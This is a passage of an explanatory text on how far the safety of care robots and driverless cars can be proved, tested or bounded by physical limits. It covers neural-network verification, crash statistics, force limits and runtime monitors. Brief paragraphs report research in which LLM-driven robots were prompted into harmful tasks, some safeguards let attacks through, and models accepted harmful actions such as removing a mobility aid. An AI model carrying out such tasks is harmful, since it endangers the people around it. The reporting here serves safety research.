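Recent work on actual robots is more modest. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, diagrams with exact mathematical rules, to check models of ethical decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same family of model checkers that Dennis and colleagues used on the grid. Its example of a property to prove is that the robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location", which a care robot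 could satisfy even if it were in the wrong room.

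## Why do learned components make proof harder?

The proofs about ethical robots covered what a robot does with its information. In most modern robots, much of that information comes from a neural network, a large formula containing numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. The care robot's network takes a camera image and outputs where the people are. If engineers could prove that it never misses the resident, they could rule out many of the cases in which the robot's information is wrong. But they would first need a precise statement of which images contain a person.

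### Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

People can recognise one another without being able to state a rule for doing it, which makes it hard to define a person in terms of the data in an image. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers. Defining a person as an upright shape with a head and two legs would leave out a woman in a wheelchair and a child crouching to pick up a ball, and it would include a life-size cardboard figure. Each correction to the definition would need further corrections.

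Developers therefore use examples: people label thousands of images, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. The labels specify the right answer only for those images. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

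Trial-and-error training has a similar weakness, since a reward can leave out things that matter, as Chen suspects happened with the G1. Safety standards don't supply the missing specification either. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

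Some learned components have useful specifications. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and advises the pilot whether to turn. Unlike individual pixels, these numbers have a clear physical meaning, so engineers could write ten exact properties, including one about what the network should output when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between hand-written and learned decision-making as a compromise, because hand-written methods are often easier to verify and learned ones cope better with large problems.

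### What a verifier can prove

For networks that process images, researchers usually verify a more modest property called local robustness. Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, and let ε be a small number. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε.

Checking local robustness doesn't require a definition of a person, but it doesn't establish that the output f(x) is correct either. If a network mistakes the resident for a coat and keeps doing so when the light changes slightly, it is locally robust at that image.

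Here is a toy detector whose "image" has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ − h₂

It outputs "person" if the score is above 0.45. For the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, we get h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.2, so the score is 0.8 and the answer is "person".

Suppose each pixel may change by up to ε = 0.05. There are infinitely many such images, so nobody can test them all. A verifier can instead replace each number with a range and calculate with the ranges:

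- x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45.
- h₁ therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
- The score is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Since 0.6 is above 0.45, the detector outputs "person" for all of these images. The method is sound because, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, each step produces a set that is certain to contain every true result.

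With ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives h₁ ≥ 0.8 and h₂ ≤ 0.4, so it guarantees only that the score is at least 0.4. The verifier must return "unknown", although the true score never falls below 0.6. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single image has both. The verifier can fix this by treating x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 and x₁ from 0.6 to 0.7 as separate cases. The calculation then guarantees a score of at least 0.5 in each case, which completes the proof.

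With ε = 0.2 the property is false. The image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2 has a score of 0.4, so the detector misses the person.

### From two pixels to seven billion weights

Splitting can take far too long in a large network. Each max(0, …) unit either outputs zero or passes its value on, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A network can encode a hard logic puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast could also solve those puzzles quickly. A computer with enough time could still verify any such network, whereas no program can solve every case of the halting problem.

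Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Checks on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of about two minutes each. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 described a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 runner-up was a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

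The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. This is a measure of how good the verifier is, and many of the networks did badly. The program proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on four sets of image networks were:

| Network | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
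| Small vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recogniser of indoor objects | up to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign readers | up to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Difficulty depends on the checks as well as the network's size. Some of the checks on the largest network let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny versions of the design behind today's large AI models, but their checks let every pixel change by one step on a 256-level brightness scale. This set also excluded images that were easy to verify or easy to attack. Another program, ACT, reported all 200 transformer checks as proved. Under the rules, such an answer stands unless somebody produces a counterexample. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

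The indoor checks are the most relevant to a care robot, because they test whether the answer stays the same when the camera moves. But they cover movements of only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and the robot's camera will move more than that whenever its wheels cross the edge of a rug.

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, has about 7 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition and roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which it resembles more closely. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), so they would probably return "unknown" for most useful questions about a model of this size.

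The instructions add another difficulty because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten words. A verifier that could only feed in texts and look at the answers might have to try every one.

Small learned controllers are more promising. One set of problems in the competition covers control tasks described by two to six numbers. Entrants must determine whether a safety property holds everywhere within stated limits, rather than only near a few test images. The winner proved the property in six of the twelve cases and refuted it in the other six. An engineer could prove something similar about the part of the care robot that keeps its arm steady, even if they still couldn't do so for the part that recognises people.

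### Conditions unlike the training data

Even a network that is locally robust at every test image may fail under distribution shift, when it is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. The competition's traffic-sign classifiers learned from German signs. The best of them classified 96.45% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only the kinds of sign that the countries share. Chinese stop signs differ from German ones by more than small changes to pixels, so local robustness would not cover the shift.

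High average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the care robot's detector finds 99.5% of people who are standing but only 50% of those in wheelchairs, and 1% of the people in the test images use a wheelchair. Its average accuracy is

0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 99%.

In a rehabilitation clinic where 40% of people use wheelchairs, the same detector would find only about 80% of the people there. If the resident begins to use a wheelchair, it will miss her half the time. The network hasn't changed, and the original 99% figure was correct for the people in the test.

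In Phoenix in December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup that was being towed facing backwards and at an angle across the road. A few minutes later, a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. It changed the software and recalled 444 vehicles. The error looks like distribution shift, although Waymo did not publish how many badly towed vehicles its training data contained.

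Some researchers try to verify networks against realistic changes instead of small changes to each pixel. In one set of problems in the competition, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and verifiers check whether the first network still classifies them all correctly. The best verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. But the proofs cover only slants that the second network can generate. An engineer who wanted such a proof for the care robot would need a network that could generate images of wheelchairs, fog on the lens and everything else that might change in the flat.

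### When the weights change

A robot could keep learning in the resident's home, or its manufacturer could retrain it and send out an update. Either may help with distribution shift, but a proof about the old weights doesn't automatically cover the new ones.

Suppose an update changes the toy detector's formula from h₁ − h₂ to h₁ − 2h₂. The original image, the only one anyone tested, now scores 0.6, so the detector still passes that test. But the image x₁ = 0.65, x₂ = 0.35 scores only 0.4, and the detector misses the person. The robustness that the verifier proved for ε = 0.05 no longer holds.

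Measured accuracy and results from simulated homes also apply only to the version of the weights that was tested. After an update, tests of the brakes, the battery and the strength of the arm remain valid if the hardware is the same. The list of hazards may need additions, for example if the update teaches the robot to carry hot pans.

The simplest solution is to freeze the weights, so that the robot doesn't learn in the flat and every robot runs a numbered version that the manufacturer has tested. The test evidence then still applies to the software, but it may not cover changes in the flat, such as the resident getting a wheelchair.

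Another proposal is to let the weights change within limits. If the toy detector's score is h₁ − w·h₂, and w may take any value between 0.8 and 1.2, then for ε = 0.05 the score is at least

0.9 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

This is above 0.45, so one proof covers every permitted value of w. The latest version of NNV, one of the verifiers in the competition, can analyse changes to weights in this way, according to Ladner and colleagues. The limits might have to be very tight in a network with billions of weights, because many small changes can add up. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe their planned changes and tests in advance. Once the plan is approved, they don't need a new application for each change that follows it.

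A manufacturer can also repeat the verification after each update. Computers can do much of this automatically, but it takes time. In one study that Ladner and colleagues describe, a researcher ran 60,000 checks on six image classifiers specially trained to be robust. About 5% of the checks were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Repeating the checks also covers only the properties that somebody thought to check before.

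### Do large models recognise danger?

Nobody can prove much about a vision-language-action model, so developers test its judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's answers about whether a robot should carry out an instruction with people's answers. It also tests whether the model does better when given various sets of written rules, including Asimov's three laws.

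*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. The researchers used AI to create 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. People supplied the correct answers, and the researchers dropped cases where those people disagreed too much.

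GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, where the best score was 74%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did much worse with videos than with text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment a robot could prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which could be too long if someone is falling.

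Another part of the benchmark tested the models on 164 pairs of images and physical limits. A typical limit was that the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and can't lift anything heavier. The models had to point to objects that the robot could handle safely. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More time to reason and extra training on such problems both improved their results. Smaller and faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse.

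Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't describe the best robots of 2026. The images and videos were also artificial, and the models answered questions without controlling a robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It adds that such a test doesn't settle what a particular robot should be allowed to do at a particular site.

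In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested several language models for discrimination as well as physical danger. They gave the models tasks that a robot might face and varied the descriptions of the people involved. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". When asked about harmful tasks, models accepted some, including taking away a person's mobility aid. These were also older models, and again no robot carried out the tasks. But a care robot with similar biases might treat some of the resident's visitors as untrustworthy.

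People can also prompt robots of this kind to perform harmful tasks, and safeguards don't always prevent it. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compared four safeguards on a benchmark of 70 cases, using a 2026 Gemini model. Three of them let through 2.9% to 10% of the attacks. The fourth, which the researchers designed themselves, stopped them all. It also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test, so it wasn't just refusing everything.

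### A good view without a proof

Some engineers would accept all these difficulties and still prefer learned perception, because it may prevent more harm than a simpler system that they can prove things about. Suppose the care robot has a laser scanner that measures distances in a flat plane just above the floor, and a rule that it must stop if anything is within half a metre. Engineers can prove that the software follows the rule, but the scanner won't detect the resident's head when she leans out of her armchair. Suppose also that the scanner misses a person in 200 out of 10,000 encounters, while a learned detector misses a person in only 10 out of 10,000 (these figures are invented). The learned detector is then much safer, even though nobody can prove that it will detect her.

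Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained to resist changes of up to 8 brightness steps in every pixel. These networks correctly classified only about 57% of a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. A verifier could confirm that the trained networks were both correct and robust for about 35% of the photographs. A care robot that used a network of this kind might bump into people more often.

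This is a strong argument for using learned perception, but it depends on the figure of 10 misses in 10,000. If that figure came from tests with few wheelchair users, it may be far too low for this resident. Even if it is right on average, most of the misses could involve the same few people, who would then be safer with the scanner. The manufacturer could use both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining a large model that reasons about dangers with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. In the flat, the detector could spot the resident's head above the scanner's plane, and the scanner could stop the robot if the detector failed to recognise her wheelchair.

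## How much safety can testing and operating records show?

Nobody can prove that the care robot's learned detector will always find the resident, but the manufacturer can run the robot for a long time and count the injuries. Finding none is evidence of safety, though showing that the injury rate is very low takes an extremely long time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one injury makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that it gets through n hours without injuring anyone is

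e^(−λn).

This falls to 0.05 when λn is about 3, so after a clean record of n hours the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that

λ < 3/n.

If a robot runs for n hours without injuring anyone, we can be 95% confident that its injury rate is below about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 hours without an injury in a mock-up flat support a claim of less than one injury per 100 hours, which few buyers would find reassuring. A record that includes injuries is still useful, but the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one injury and 6.3/n after two.

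A manufacturer can collect hours much faster with many robots. If 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, they add 40,000 hours a day:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Injury-free hours needed | Time for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one injury per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 7.5 days |
| Less than one per 10 million hours | 30 million | 750 days |
| Less than one per billion hours | 3 billion | about 205 years |

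These robots would work 14.6 million hours a year, so even at a rate of one serious injury per 10 million hours, they would seriously injure one or two people a year.

A robot that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true rate of serious injuries is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without one. To have an 80% chance, its rate must be about 13 times lower than the target.

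The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, and few manufacturers would go 750 days without an update. The injuries have to be independent, but a fault shared by all 10,000 robots could cause many at once. The homes in the test must resemble those of later buyers, although people who volunteer for a trial may be healthier and have fewer toddlers visiting. Finally, somebody has to report every injury, and a resident who is afraid of losing her robot might blame a bruise on a door.

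### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before care robots were sold. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

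Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the popular shortcut of removing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers removed the first bug, but on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after they removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

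Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, then sees it run for a time t without failing, should believe it has only about an even chance of running for another t without failing. On this reasoning, 30 million hours without failure give about even odds of 30 million more, and very little assurance about the next three billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

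The best-known calculation of this kind is about cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the distance is

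n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real driverless cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars before their release.

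### Faster ways to collect evidence

Computers can simulate many homes or streets at once, faster than real time. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic to uncover unexpected failures. Its developers used it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 6,000 trials, they estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. However, they gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by camera errors.

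An injury rate from a simulation holds only if the simulator produces accidents as often as the real world does. If rugs never slip in a simulated flat, a billion simulated hours provide no evidence about slipping rugs. Engineers can check simulated brakes, floors and walking speeds against measurements, but they can't easily check the rarest simulated accidents, because they have so few real ones to compare them with.

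Testers can save more time by searching for failures deliberately. Suppose a toddler runs in front of the care robot once in 100,000 hours of normal use. The simulator can make this happen in every trial. If the robot hits the toddler in 2 out of 1,000 trials, the estimated rate is

1/100,000 × 2/1,000 = one collision per 50 million hours.

A few thousand trials can thus give an estimate that would otherwise take many millions of hours. But its accuracy depends on the figure of one in 100,000 and on how realistically the simulated toddler moves, and it covers only this type of accident.

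Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for slow systems. If a system responds once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to their standard would take about 16 months. Testing a system that responds ten times a second would still take more than a million years. Someone also has to check whether each response was right, which may take longer than producing it.

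Another approach is to list the situations that a robot should handle and test it in each. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in simulations of them. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but weaker evidence about mistakes that people seldom make, such as misjudging the path of a pickup towed backwards. The results of such tests therefore depend on how complete the list is as well as on the simulator.

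Engineers usually have some evidence about a robot before it starts work, which may include proofs about its software or long experience with the same motors. Conservative Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the operating record, using the most pessimistic assumption that the evidence allows.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the robot can't seriously injure anyone. The pessimistic assumption is that if they are wrong, its injury rate is only just above the target, r, of one per 10 million hours. (A more dangerous robot would probably have injured somebody already.) After n hours without a serious injury, the probability that the robot misses the target is

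0.1e^(−rn) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−rn)).

If the engineers start out 90% sure, their doubt falls to 5% after about 7.5 million hours, so the 10,000 robots would need 187 days instead of 750. If they start out 94% sure, 48 days would be enough, and at 95% they would not need to test at all. The result depends heavily on this initial confidence, which the engineers have to justify in some other way. Even 90% would be hard to defend for a robot strong enough to lift a person.

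### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo has the best operating record of any robot that works among the public. According to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
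|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo taxi hit something or was hit on the road, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

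Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals as graphs, and their width can be estimated from its crash counts. Its taxis had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human rate is right, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries the counts are only 3 and 58, so the range is wider, from about 85% to 99%. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human rate.

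*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the earlier comparisons that Waymo's researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. Over the first 7.1 million miles, the taxis had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, close to the latest figure. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with few safety features. Waymo's crash rate can't be compared with that of sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, partly accounted for the age of the cars. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability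 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, went through the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

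The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the taxis had 4% more crashes than human drivers, although the sample there was small. Waymo claims a much larger reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes, but the two analyses cover different types of crashes and different periods, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the streets its taxis use.

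IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system as too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The researchers identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate either company's crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every company but cannot show how often crashes occur.

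### Too few miles to compare deaths

By June 2026 Waymo had almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they calculated that distance for cars that kill nobody. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. The taxi apparently did nothing wrong, but American death rates include crashes regardless of who caused them. With even one death in 271.3 million miles, the rule gives an upper limit of

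4.7 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

This is above the national rate for human drivers, 1.09, so the record doesn't rule out that Waymo's taxis are involved in more deaths per mile than human drivers. That seems unlikely given how few serious injuries they are involved in. But Waymo reports that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths. The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and rural roads.

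### Faults that the averages did not predict

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because its software could drive them into chains, gates and similar barriers. That December it recalled about 3,000 because they could illegally pass school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had recorded about twenty such cases, some after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem.

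Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases. A taxi that passes a school bus when no child is crossing doesn't add to the number of crashes, so Waymo's injury rate could look excellent while all its taxis shared a fault that might one day kill a child. Regulators learned about the fault from video and from complaints by the school district.

In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and US regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the taxi had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the collision. It also said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, which would mean that the taxi did better than a person but still injured a child.

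Waymo's record therefore supports the claim that its taxis are safer than human drivers where they have operated, which is mainly on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the taxis use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The taxis also occasionally received advice from remote staff. The record doesn't support the claim that they never harm anyone, because it includes 183 crashes in which someone was injured. Being safer than human drivers also doesn't settle how much risk people should accept.

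### Robots without a record

Humanoid and care robots have no comparable record. Their manufacturers don't publish how many hours the robots spend near people, and no national system records all the injuries the robots cause. Counting the robots in use doesn't help much, because a robot that dances behind a barrier for ten minutes a day provides little evidence about the safety of one that lifts people out of bed.

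Comparing care robots with human carers would be difficult even if manufacturers published their robots' operating hours. Police forces and road agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, but nobody keeps similar figures on how often family members drop, scald or bruise the people they look after. Many of these injuries happen in private, and a carer may not want to report them. Care tasks also differ more than miles of driving do, so someone could make a robot's injury rate look better by having it spend more hours folding laundry.

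The care robot's manufacturer could start by testing its original promise of less than one injury needing a doctor per 100,000 hours. This would take 300,000 injury-free hours, which 10,000 robots could complete in just over a week, but they would be in people's homes before anyone knew whether the promise was true. A pilot with 100 robots would expose far fewer people to the risk but take 750 days.

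## What can physical limits and automatic safeguards guarantee?

The care robot's manufacturer can't prove that its learned software is harmless, and collecting a test record good enough to replace a proof could take years. But the manufacturer can still limit the damage the software can do. Engineers leave the complicated controller unproved and rely on safeguards simple enough to check, such as a weak motor, a reliable brake or a runtime monitor, which watches the robot in operation and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

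### Making a collision mild

A motor too weak to hurt anyone is the most dependable limit, because no software error can make it stronger. If the robot has to be stronger than that, engineers limit its moving mass, its speed and the force of any contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits for 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, includes these values:

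| Part of the body | Force (newtons) | Pressure (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |

These limits apply when the robot clamps someone. A brief bump is allowed to reach twice these limits, except on the face and skull. Designers have to keep the robot away from the head where possible, and contact with the eyes or larynx is never acceptable.

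The pressure limits come from a study in Mainz that measured when pressure began to hurt 100 volunteers. Each limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so about three quarters of them were at or below it. A person pressed at exactly the limit would probably feel some pain. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. But an 82-year-old's skin may tear more easily than the volunteers' skin would.

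A robot has to respect both the force limit and the pressure limit. The care robot's maximum of 50 newtons is below every force limit in the table. But if the robot presses the corner of a tray against the resident's forearm with that force, and the corner touches only a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the forearm's limit of 180 to 190.

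Engineers can also convert a force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. They treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, which stores an energy of F²/2k when a force F compresses it. The energy of the collision must not exceed this, so the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(km), where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

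For a bump on the chest, F is 280 newtons and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving part of the arm weighs 10 kilograms and the chest is treated as weighing 40 kilograms, then m is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the moving part weighed twice as much, the limit would fall to 0.48 metres per second.

These limits cover the impact itself, not what the robot is carrying. A slow arm could pass a force test while holding a kitchen knife or a bowl of hot soup. The pressure limit would rule out the knife, because its thin edge concentrates the force, but not the soup. When Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots introduced the specification, she said that even a "wimpy" robot needs proper guarding if it handles a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

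The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the method for measuring force and pressure is now in an annex that gives guidance, while the formula for keeping a safe distance is in an annex that sets requirements. The thresholds may change again, because a project to revise them began in June 2025 (DIN, *Collaborative Safety*).

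The care robot's manufacturer can use these numbers but can't certify the robot under this standard. The standard's second part, which covers complete robot applications, excludes household products, healthcare and lifting people (ISO, 2025). It also excludes hazards from processing food and from dangerous loads such as acids.

### Keeping far enough away

A robot moving too fast to keep a collision within the force limits has to stop before it touches anyone. Suppose the care robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the resident, who is walking towards it at 1.6. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

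- During the reaction time the robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres.
- While braking it travels 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres, which makes 0.675 metres in all.
- Braking takes 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 seconds, so the resident has 0.7 seconds in which to walk 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres.

The robot must therefore start to react when she is about 1.8 metres away. Engineers add allowances for sensor error and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The values in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) give allowances totalling 12 centimetres, which brings the distance to about 1.92 metres.

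The guarantee is that the robot will have stopped by the time she reaches it. She can still walk into it and bruise herself. The guarantee also depends on her speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the standard value as 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching arm. A grandson running at 3 metres a second would cover 2.1 metres in the same 0.7 seconds, so he would collide with the robot while it was still moving.

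The robot still has to come closer than this to hand her a cup of tea. In the factory cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows down gradually as a person crosses an outer zone and stops when the person enters an inner one. The care robot could slow down in the same way, but instead of stopping, it could continue at a speed low enough to meet the force limits. It would have to monitor its distance from her when moving fast and its force when close to her.

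### Overruling the controller

A distance rule works well for a robot that only has to stop. Engineers have developed more general monitors for robots that must keep working while avoiding danger.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. Engineers prove that the backup can bring the robot to safety from any state in a certain region. The complex controller normally runs the robot, and a monitor switches to the backup just before the robot would leave that region. For the care robot, the backup could be to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and the region would contain every state in which braking at that rate still leaves enough room to stop.

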